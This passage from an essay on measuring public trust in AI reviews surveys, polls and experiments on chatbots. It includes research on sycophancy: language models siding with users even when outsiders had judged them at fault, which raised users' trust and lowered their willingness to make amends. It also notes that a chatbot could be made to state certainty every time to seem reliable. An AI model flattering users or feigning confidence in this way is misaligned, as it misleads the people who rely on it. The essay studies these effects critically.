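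When one vaccine fails, people who trust vaccines only because an agency persuaded them are probably the least able to limit their distrust to that vaccine. Like many of the Filipino parents who came to doubt the measles vaccine, they have no separate reason to trust the others.

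## The Melbourne and KPMG survey of trust in AI in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. It was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and lowest in Finland, at 25%.

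The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, which paid for the study together with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They say they conducted it independently. KPMG sells assurance, and the researchers asked whether independent assurance would make people more willing to trust an AI system. It was the least popular of the eight safeguards they asked about, though 74% said yes.

### Who answered

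The survey had between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents in each country, so the 46% is in effect an average of the countries' results, with Latvia counting as much as India.

The respondents belonged to online research panels. In most countries they matched the population on age, gender and region, but in several emerging economies they were far better educated than the population. About 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree, as did 82% of the Egyptians and 78% of the Nigerians. This matters because 52% of graduates across the survey were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of non-graduates.

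The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education. But the adjustment only compares similar people on different panels, such as Indian and German graduates, and can't supply the opinions of people who are never online. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the survey found the highest AI use among workers in emerging economies, whereas in data on whole populations, AI use rises with national income. The panels in poorer countries therefore probably contained unusually keen users. Since people who use AI more also tend to trust it more (the correlation is 0.48), the true gap in trust is probably smaller than 18 points.

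### What counts as trusting AI

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as psychologists do, as a willingness to be vulnerable. They measured it with seven questions, such as how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system, or to give it personal information so that it could do something for them. Nine other questions covered perceived trustworthiness, including whether AI systems produce accurate output and are safe to use. A separate question covered how much people accepted or approved of the use of AI.

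| Measure | Result | Answers that count |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% | Somewhat, mostly or completely willing |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 58% | Somewhat agree, agree or strongly agree |
| See them as technically able | 65% | Same |
| See them as safe and ethical | 52% | Same |
| Accept the use of AI | 72% | Moderately, highly or completely |
| Accept it to a high degree | 33% | Highly or completely |

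These questions measure trust and trustworthiness separately, unlike the older scale that Schlicker and colleagues criticised. The scoring is the opposite of the Vaccine Confidence Index's, since a person who is only "somewhat willing" to trust AI counts in full towards the 46%. The choice of cut-off makes a large difference, so a company could truthfully report that 72% of people accept AI while a critic reports that 33% do so to a high degree.

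The survey also partly addressed O'Neill's question, "To do what?" Each respondent read a description of one randomly chosen kind of AI and answered the questions about it. Of those who read about AI in healthcare, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI (which writes text and makes images), and 42% for AI in hiring and promotion.

But the descriptions did not include a product name, a maker or an error rate. The healthcare description said that the system was "used to improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors use it to inform their decisions. Gillespie and colleagues think that people's trust in doctors may partly explain healthcare's higher score. Even for healthcare AI, the answers depended on what people had to risk, with 57% willing to share information with a system but only 48% willing to rely on its output.

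The ten-point spread between four very different uses might indicate what Lee and See call low resolution, or it might be about right if the four are about equally reliable. To find out, researchers would need to know how reliable each use is and have respondents rate more than one, which no respondent in this survey did. Two patients whose hospitals use software of very different quality could read the same description, both tick "somewhat willing", and both count as trusting AI.

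### A model in which confidence explains trust

Gillespie and colleagues also built a structural equation model, a statistical method for estimating how strongly several attitudes predict another when all are considered together. Their model has four predictors.

| Predictor of trust | What it combines | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe; confidence that governments, companies and others will use it in the public interest | 0.62 |
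| Motivational | Expected benefits | 0.23 |
| Knowledge | Self-rated knowledge and skill, AI training, awareness of where AI is used | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 |

The strengths are in standard deviations. If two people differ by one standard deviation in institutional confidence and are alike on the other predictors, the model predicts that their trust will differ by 0.62 standard deviations. Trust in turn predicts acceptance, with a strength of 0.43. Together, the predictors of trust account for 79% of its variation.

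That is a very high share for a survey of attitudes, probably in part because the predictors overlap with what they predict. The model's measure of trust combines willingness to trust AI with perceived trustworthiness, which includes the belief that AI is safe. The strongest predictor includes the belief that current rules make AI safe. Anyone with a generally good opinion of AI will tend to hold both beliefs.

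The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Gillespie and colleagues call the predictors "drivers" and describe their influence, but they warn in the appendix against inferring causes from this kind of data. Someone may trust AI because she has confidence in her government, or she may have found a chatbot helpful and assumed that those in charge are doing a decent job.

Some 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the existing laws were adequate. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have approved of laws they didn't know about. They may have had good indirect reasons, such as a government that usually regulates new products well. But if so, people in places with stronger rules should have had more confidence in them. Gillespie and colleagues compared countries under the European Union's AI Act with other advanced economies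 and found no difference in either awareness of regulation or its perceived adequacy. They note that the Act's first obligations began in February 2025, just after the survey ended, so respondents hadn't yet seen them applied.

### Literacy that respondents grade themselves

People who said they knew more about AI also trusted it more. Among those with some AI training, 60% were willing to trust AI, compared with 37% of those without. Gillespie and colleagues call AI literacy a "cross-cutting enabler" and recommend that governments and employers invest in it.

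Almost all of this literacy is self-reported. About half of respondents (48%) said they had little knowledge of AI, but 60% said they could use it effectively, and 55% said they could judge the accuracy of its answers, an ability the survey did not test.

The survey included a small objective test, in which people said whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Nearly half (47%) didn't know that social media does. But the right answer was "yes" all three times, so someone who assumed that all technology uses AI would have got full marks. The test also didn't cover when and how often AI systems go wrong, which people need to know to place their trust well.

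The most the link establishes is that people who feel confident about using AI also feel confident about AI. There are several possible reasons:

- Understanding AI may reveal that it deserves more trust than people expect.
- People who already like AI may be the ones who sign up for courses.
- Both may reflect income. Of people with high incomes, 69% were willing to trust AI and 70% had some training, compared with 32% and 18% of people with low incomes.
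- Some people may give favourable answers to most questions, whether about themselves or about AI.

A proper test might even make the link disappear, and that could be good news. Suppose that knowledgeable people trust good systems more than other people do and bad systems less. Averaged over all systems, their trust could be the same as everyone else's. A literacy course that taught people to discriminate would then look like a failure in a survey of this kind, while a course that was really an advertisement would look like a success. (Experiments on chatbot users have since tested literacy instead of asking about it.)

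In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% by 2024. The share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people have learned AI's limits by using it, and they describe the similar fall in employees' trust as probably a "healthy recalibration".

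They may be right, but average self-rated knowledge of AI did not change between the two surveys, and neither did awareness of where AI is used. People can, however, learn that a chatbot makes things up without feeling better informed. A bigger difficulty is that the 2022 survey didn't cover generative AI, so the comparison only shows a fall in trust in AI in general, healthcare AI and hiring AI. If people lost trust in diagnostic software because a chatbot had invented a reference, that looks less like recalibration and more like what happened in the Philippines, where a scare over a dengue vaccine also reduced trust in the measles vaccine.

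The meaning of "AI in general" had also changed. The 2022 survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, when the phrase might have made people think of a voice assistant or a film recommendation. As with the CDC, people who answered the same question two years later were partly judging something different.

### Two-thirds relied on AI without checking

In the survey, 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, but this includes 24% who had done so "rarely", which leaves 42% who did it at least sometimes. Similarly, 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but only 31% had done so more often than rarely.

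Gillespie and colleagues call such use complacent. Some of it surely is, given the mistakes. But the 66% would also include an employee who looks up every legal citation a chatbot gives her and doesn't check a synonym it suggests, and she is using the tool sensibly. To tell her apart from a careless colleague, researchers would have to ask what the output was, how much depended on it, and whether it was right.

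The figure isn't a good measure of trust either. Only 53% of employees said they were willing to trust AI at work, and 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use it, which gives them a reason to rely on it whether or not they trust it.

### ChatGPT, its maker and its maker's boss

Most other trackers measure trust in something narrower than "AI systems", and the results depend heavily on what that is. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from Morning Consult, a polling firm that asks people every day whether they trust thousands of brands "to do the right thing". It reports net trust, which is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In the United States, ChatGPT scores +18 and its maker, OpenAI, scores about +9.

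People trust the company's boss even less. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a CNBC poll that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives on the list, at 35%.

| What Americans rated | What they might trust it to do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Nothing specified | 63% trust it a little or not at all | Laughlin |
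| ChatGPT | Do the right thing | Net +18 | Laughlin |
| OpenAI | Do the right thing | Net +9 | Laughlin |
| AI companies | Use AI responsibly | Net −14 | Laughlin |
| Themselves | Use AI responsibly | Net +16 | Laughlin |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Act responsibly on AI | 69% of those aged 18–34 don't trust him | Wilkins |
| The US government | Regulate AI responsibly | 31% trust it | Stanford HAI |

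In the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, people outside the United States have also tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that build them.

Some of the gap comes from how pollsters calculate net trust, which is close to zero for any brand that few people know, however much those few like it. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, scores about +8, almost the same as OpenAI. But 73% of Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44% for OpenAI. Among those with an opinion, about 65% trust Anthropic and 58% trust OpenAI. Unfamiliarity may also affect the executives' scores, since a young person who has never heard of Alex Karp, who runs the software firm Palantir, has no reason to say that she trusts him. Karp came last, with 81% choosing "don't trust".

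The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference in opinion, for which there are good reasons. Users judge a chatbot mainly by whether it helps them, and they can see that it often does, but they know the company from news stories about layoffs, lawsuits and deepfakes. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, they have primary cues about the product and only secondary cues about its maker. The two judgements also concern different things, so someone can think that a chatbot writes excellent letters and that its maker puts profit before the public good. The Melbourne results fit this explanation, since more people thought AI was technically able than thought it was safe and ethical.

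For some purposes, though, it makes little sense to trust the chatbot more than the company. Whatever a user tells ChatGPT about her divorce goes to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can change how the chatbot behaves overnight. Someone who distrusts OpenAI with her data is therefore mistaken to trust ChatGPT with her secrets, but not to trust it with a soup recipe. Morning Consult's wording doesn't distinguish between these cases, because "the right thing" could mean either giving a good recipe or keeping a secret.

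The main argument for asking about each object of trust separately is that opposite changes can cancel out in the answers to a single question. Suppose that in one year a company halves its chatbot's error rate and a newspaper reveals that the company has been selling users' conversations. Attentive people would trust the chatbot's answers more and the company less, but their answers to a single question about trust in AI might not change. The 2018 survey in the Philippines had the same defect because it used the single word "vaccines". A question about AI as a whole would carry the same risk in the surveys of Larson's Global Listening Project.

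Some pollsters ask narrower questions. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) specifies a chatbot run by the federal government that answers questions about government services, so respondents know who operates the system and what it is for. But the question still combines trust in the chatbot with trust in the government. In Morning Consult's data, the federal government has the lowest net trust to use AI responsibly of any body listed, at −28, so a low score for the chatbot might reflect distrust of its operator. Asking about the same chatbot run by someone else would separate the two. A month later, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covered the leaders of all major AI companies at once, and the words "in general" invite the averaging that O'Neill complained about.

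Trust in regulators varies just as much from one regulator to another. Stanford HAI reports that in a 2025 poll of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

### One chatbot in 28 countries

Laughlin's figures for trust in ChatGPT come close to a natural experiment, because ChatGPT is much the same product everywhere. Net trust is +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +21 in Japan and +3 in Canada. This reverses Jacovi and colleagues' test, since the system stays roughly constant while trust varies by 77 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from something other than how good ChatGPT is.

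Part of the gap could still be reasonable, because people's circumstances differ. A chatbot that is a poor substitute for a Canadian doctor may be a great help to someone who lives a day's journey from any doctor. But that is mainly a reason to find the chatbot useful, and doesn't make its answers more accurate in Lagos than in Toronto. Chatbots probably work no better in Hausa than in English. Some of the gap probably reflects differences in how people answer surveys, and Morning Consult's samples may be biased towards educated, urban people, as the Melbourne ones are.

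Similarly, in the United States, average net trust in the same ten AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 to 7.4 between October 2025 and April 2026, while it stayed near 18 among Republicans. Partisanship seems to affect trust in AI companies, much as it affects trust in the CDC.

Comparing AI brands with other brands can at least reveal habits in how people answer surveys. Americans in Generation Z, the youngest adults, have much lower net trust in AI brands than millennials do (4 versus 18), but Laughlin notes that they give low scores to brands of all kinds. AI as a whole is the tenth most distrusted of 198 product categories, and tobacco is the most distrusted. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* likewise found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms but a far worse one of tobacco and gambling firms. These rankings show that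 people don't simply dislike every industry, but they don't show whether AI ranks where it should.

Pew has come closer to checking the public's answers. In 2024 it put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 84% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. Only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect on elections. The gap on medical care doesn't establish that the public trusts medical AI too little. Pew defined experts as people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work involved AI, so they have a stake in the answer as well as knowledge of the subject. Nor can anyone yet check the forecasts, which run to 2044. A hospital's record of missed tumours would be a much better benchmark than the experts' opinions.

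### Acceptable risk in European policy

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks, and the EU presents it as a way to make AI trustworthy. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that this confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, because the law in effect treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable.

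People can accept an AI system without it being trustworthy. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that wrongly accuses two in every hundred claimants of fraud. Officials may accept this because the program saves money and staff correct most of the errors. It is reasonable for them to weigh the harm against the benefit, but their decision doesn't make the program more accurate or the office more honest. A different government could weigh the same facts and reject the program.

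Laux and his co-authors also reviewed earlier research on trust in AI in the public sector. They concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple, that it is uncertain whether this kind of regulation will make citizens trust AI, and that people may trust the systems more or less than is warranted.

A defender of the Act could reply that a law has to set a threshold, and that inspectors can check whether a company has assessed and reduced its risks. It is hard to see how they would check for trustworthiness in any richer sense. This argument supports the rules well, but it is a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy", which implies that the matter is settled when officials have only decided that the risk is worth taking.

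The Melbourne survey suggests that the public distinguishes accepting AI from trusting it. 72% of respondents accepted the use of AI at least moderately, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a quarter accepted something they weren't willing to trust. The exact share means little because the questions used different scales. A government that took the 72% as a sign of trust would make the mistake that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe.

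### The case for tracking opinion anyway

Gillespie and colleagues take a position on trust that O'Neill could agree with. They write that well-placed trust rests on accurate assessments of a system's benefits, limits and safeguards, and that high trust isn't simply a goal in itself. They warn against treating the lower trust in advanced economies as a deficit, and suggest that it may be "appropriate rational caution" given the current state of governance.

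Other parts of their report suggest the opposite. It introduces trust as central to the "sustained acceptance and adoption" of AI, which is the motive that Knowles and Richards noticed in most people who call trust important, and it recommends ways to strengthen trust and reassure the public. It also explains the trust levels in both groups of countries favourably. It describes low trust in Finland as rational caution and high trust in Nigeria as "not based on blind optimism", because people in emerging economies report as many harms from AI as anyone else and more benefits. Either explanation may be correct, but without a benchmark, the report could have explained almost any level of trust just as favourably.

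Their better argument for the survey is that governments and companies are making decisions about AI that affect everyone, and ought to know what people want and what has happened to them. The public is the best authority on many of these questions. If 70% of people say they want AI to be regulated, no safety record could prove them wrong about what they want. When 43% say they have experienced or seen harm from AI, such as a loss of privacy or an inaccurate result, their answers are fallible, but regulators can use them to decide where to look. The problem is specific to trust, because people can be wrong about whether AI deserves it and the survey cannot detect that.

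Repeating the survey could partly fix this, with the 2024 round as a baseline from before the AI Act's obligations began. If a later round used the same wording, researchers could see whether confidence had risen in countries that enforce the Act and stayed level in countries that do little to enforce it. People in both groups would have heard much the same announcements from Brussels, so a difference between them would be some evidence that confidence follows enforcement.

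## Chatbot experiments in which trust rises without accuracy

Experimenters can check whether people trust the right systems, which Gillespie and colleagues could not do for their respondents. They can show one group a chatbot that answers correctly and another group one that doesn't, or change how a chatbot talks while keeping its answers the same. Several teams have used one of these methods, mostly with American volunteers recruited online.

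### Failures that anyone can see

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed each of 1,485 Americans two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a driverless car. The AI failed in one of the two. In the videos without a failure, the chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the car drove through a city without trouble. In the videos with a failure, the chatbot said that the sky is brown, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in the 12-question trust scale from 2000 that Schlicker and colleagues criticised, which is scored from 1 to 7.

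| Video | Average trust | Average distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives right answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

By Jacovi and colleagues' test, much of this trust was warranted, because it was more than two points lower when the AI was worse. But anyone can tell that an answer calling the sky brown is wrong. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

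The study also casts doubt on the usual way of scoring the scale. Seven of its questions express trust and five express suspicion. The scale's creators found that the two sets of answers were nearly opposite, with a correlation of about −0.95, so many researchers reverse-score the five suspicion questions and average all twelve into one score. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70. A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as separate dimensions fitted their data much better than a one-dimensional model, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit.

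Suppose one person happily uses a chatbot for poems but double-checks every reference it gives, and answers 6 to all 12 questions. Another has barely heard of chatbots and answers 2 to all 12. Their combined scores are 4.3 and 3.7, just either side of the scale's midpoint, so both people look lukewarm. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show that the first has strong reasons for both and the second has few for either. Scharowski and colleagues think the first kind of user may be ideal.

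The two dimensions may be a product of question wording, as the paper acknowledges. All five distrust questions are worded negatively, and people who skim or misread negative questions can create a second dimension by accident. Trust and distrust are also far from independent, since a correlation of −0.70 means they share about half their variation. Reporting both scores still seems worthwhile, because it takes no extra effort and the scores can always be averaged later.

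### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants living in the United States to judge answers they mostly could not check. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Because participants gave probabilities, Schlicker and colleagues' objection that trust and accuracy have no common unit doesn't apply.

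The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

They measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence:

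calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of six answers, three of which are right, and 60% confident in each of four others, two of which are right. Her confidence is 40 points too high in the first group and 10 points too high in the second, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. People's error was about 29 points in the experiments with GPT-3.5, and it was much larger than the model's in every experiment that used the models' ordinary explanations. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

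Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's discrimination and people's.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|---|
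| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, using the model's confidence to choose between them would identify the right one about three times in four, while people would identify it about three times in five. The explanations left out most of the information about the model's mistakes that its probabilities contained.

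Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

All three models are now old, and later ones get far more questions of this kind right. Higher accuracy could shrink the calibration gap even if people's judgement didn't improve. Suppose people gave every answer a confidence of 85%. Their calibration error would be 30 points for a model that was right 55% of the time and only 5 points for one that was right 90% of the time, though they would be no better at spotting wrong answers.

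### Length and confident wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with three lengths (long, short or no explanation). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Different participants saw the same question in different versions.

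People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Longer explanations therefore produce trust by persuasion, raising confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The stated level of certainty also had a strong effect, and the researchers could make this cue useful. They kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, such as "not sure" on a question where its confidence was low. Both gaps were clearly narrower in these judgements, though people's calibration error was still generally larger than the model's.

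The result is promising, but it is a simulation. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently reflected its uncertainty. Participants saw a mixture in which "I am sure" was often false. People who used a chatbot with reliable wording for a month might learn to rely on that wording more than these participants did. Matching the wording also didn't help participants answer more questions correctly. They could tell better which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know the right ones and, unlike ordinary users, couldn't look them up.

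Participants could not tell whether "I am sure" was true. A developer who wanted a chatbot to seem reliable could have it express certainty every time, and people would probably believe it, at least at first. The open vaccine figures in Petersen's experiment had the same weakness.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Flattery is harder to detect in advice about a quarrel than in answers to trivia questions, because such advice often has no agreed right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models a large set of requests for advice and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. Even when readers of a Reddit forum had judged that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the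 models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. The researchers built two versions of this chatbot from GPT-4o. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

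| Effect of agreement, compared with disagreement | Imagined disputes | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI as capable and reliable | +6% (first experiment) | +8% |
| Rating of the AI as moral and honest | +6% (first experiment) | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% (first experiment) | +13% |

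Cheng and colleagues call the two ratings of the AI "trust", though questions about whether a chatbot is truthful or capable are about its trustworthiness. The increases are modest, but in the imagined disputes trust rose when it should have fallen, because the agreeing chatbot sided with a user whom a crowd of outsiders had found at fault. Participants often described this chatbot as fair or honest. The preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever chatbot they had used, so they did not seem to notice the agreeing chatbot's bias towards them.

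The live chat is more realistic but harder to interpret. Nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right. The disagreeing chatbot was no more honest than the flattering one, since it would have condemned the user whatever had happened. People who trusted either chatbot were therefore trusting one that ignored the facts. The researchers also had no neutral version, because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is hard to say whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it, as with Petersen's vaccine messages.

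In one experiment, researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but a flattering reply changed their view of the dispute by about as much either way. Everett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on AI moral advisers. So a survey that found falling trust in chatbots would be poor evidence that chatbots were losing influence.

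### Tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge

In the Melbourne survey, people who said they knew more about AI trusted it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it, and found that those with lower scores were generally keener to use AI.

Seven studies mostly suggest that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. In the study with the most representative sample, 1,006 American adults took a 25-question test on AI and then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as designing a business plan or thinking up a funny story. For every ten extra questions a person got right, preference for the AI was about one point lower on a seven-point scale. Among 234 American undergraduates, those with lower scores were more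 willing to have a chatbot write their assignments. In four informal polls by the researchers, about two-thirds to three-quarters of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 insurance executives they asked said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

The weakest of the seven studies compares 27 countries. It found more enthusiasm for AI in countries with less AI "talent", but the talent index counts things like job titles and programming activity, so it measures a country's specialists more than its public.

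Tully and colleagues explain the link by a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may be awed that it does. Low scorers did find AI more magical, but in the representative sample this explained less than half of the link. In another study, low scorers thought AI was less capable than high scorers did, and they feared it more. Their enthusiasm evidently did not come from a belief that AI works well, so it is doubtful that they would lose much of it if AI got worse. Tully and colleagues advise companies that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal, and that an "aura of magic" may help sell it to people who know little about it. They also ask companies not to exploit these customers.

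These findings and the Melbourne survey's can both be right, for at least three reasons.

Self-rated knowledge differs from tested knowledge. Someone who enjoys new gadgets may feel well informed about AI and also trust it, whatever she would score on a test. In one of Tully's studies, with 401 people, those who described themselves as ready for new technology had used AI more, while those who scored higher on the test had used it less. Self-described readiness is similar to self-rated knowledge, though not the same. Feeling knowledgeable also doesn't seem to help much. In Steyvers's experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated themselves highly on a topic were not clearly better at judging the model's answers about it (0.600 against 0.579).

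The studies also measured different outcomes. Tully and colleagues asked mainly about wanting to use AI, while the Melbourne team's measure of trust included beliefs about what AI can do. High scorers in Tully and colleagues' work thought AI more capable, so if the Melbourne survey had used a proper test, people who scored higher might have rated AI's ability higher but wanted to use it less.

The type of task also matters. In Tully's last study, one group considered tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and another considered more mechanical ones, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Low scorers were keener than high scorers on AI for the human tasks, but less keen on it for the mechanical ones. Preference for AI was an estimated 1.7 points higher for the mechanical tasks than for the human ones among people with a fairly high score (one standard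 deviation above average), and 0.6 points higher among people with a fairly low score.

Knowledgeable people thus drew sharper distinctions, but the studies don't show whether those distinctions were right, because nobody measured how well an AI did any of these tasks. Chatbots have made many mistakes when checking facts. The studies also compare people who already differ, so they can't show that taking a course would change anyone's enthusiasm.

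### Labels as a substitute for checking

If most people can't judge an answer or a system, an auditor could do it for them and label the product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302 chosen to match the census. They consider labels a promising way to tell the public that experts have audited an AI. Scharowski's dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presents the work as a search for ways to raise warranted trust.

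Evidence from elsewhere on whether labels raise trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, and research on online shops in which seals raised trust. It also describes a theory that a label raises trust only up to a certain level of trustworthiness. If that is correct, labels would help weak products most, and people would distinguish less between a weak product and a strong one when both carry the label.

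An experiment showing that people trust a system more when it has a label measures how persuasive the label is. To find out whether that trust is warranted, researchers would also have to check how often bad systems get the label.

### Changing reliability and manner separately

Each of these experiments covers part of what a full test would need. Scharowski's videos varied how reliable an AI was but deliberately kept its way of speaking the same. Steyvers's rewritten explanations come closer, since both right and wrong answers appeared in every style, but participants judged single answers, not a chatbot whose record they had come to know. An experiment in Cheng's 2026 study varied agreement and tone (warm or neutral) separately. Tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. Its only reliable effect on their view of the AI was that the agreeing reply seemed more moral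 by a smaller margin when the tone was warm. Flattery seems to work through its content rather than its tone, so instructing a chatbot to sound more neutral would probably not help.

Agreement isn't reliability, however. A fuller experiment would give people one of four chatbots for several weeks, each either accurate or inaccurate and either friendly or reserved. Imagine these average trust ratings out of 10:

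| | Reserved | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Accuracy raises trust by half a point here and friendliness raises it by a whole point, so people trust the friendly, inaccurate chatbot more than the reserved, accurate one. A study that varied only accuracy would correctly show that people trust more accurate chatbots more. But it wouldn't reveal that a company could gain more trust by making its chatbot friendlier than by correcting its mistakes.

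### From a few hundred volunteers to a whole public

The direction of an effect is probably the result that best generalises to people outside the experiments. The experiments randomly assigned who read a long explanation or talked to a flattering chatbot, so the groups should have differed in little else. The effects appeared in hundreds of Americans of different ages, and there is no obvious reason why other people would be immune. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and Cheng and colleagues warn that views on what counts as flattery, or as good behaviour in a quarrel, may differ elsewhere.

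The size of an effect carries over less well to everyday use, and absolute levels hardly carry over at all. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, which is why the models got only 50% to 63% right. People might overestimate the models much less on everyday questions, so the study doesn't show that the public overestimates chatbots by 29 points.

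The sessions were also short, about 11 minutes for Scharowski's survey and 20 for Cheng's live chat. People who use a chatbot for a year will catch some of its errors and may learn when to doubt it. They may also become attached to one that always agrees with them, especially since people who used the flattering chatbot said they were more likely to return to it. An experiment that assigns people a chatbot can't measure this, because people choose their own outside the laboratory.

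Participants also had little at stake. Steyvers's participants lost nothing by believing a wrong answer about physics, and Jacovi and colleagues would say there is no trust to measure without some risk. People might check an answer more carefully before taking a medicine. The live chats involved real relationships, but the researchers kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

National surveys include many people who rarely or never use a chatbot and know AI mainly from the news, at work or through decisions that others use it to make about them. The length, wording and flattery of a chatbot's answers can affect these people's trust only indirectly. A chatbot's manner also can't easily explain why trust in ChatGPT varies so much between countries. The experiments identify features that can raise a trust score without any gain in accuracy, but researchers would have to study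 a particular country to find out how much of its score comes from them.

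## Driverless taxis and their safety record

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Their operators must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, about any crash that injures someone. Pollsters have also asked Americans about self-driving vehicles for years. Researchers can therefore compare trust with a track record, which they could not do for the "AI systems" in the Melbourne survey.

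### Trust and fear since 2018

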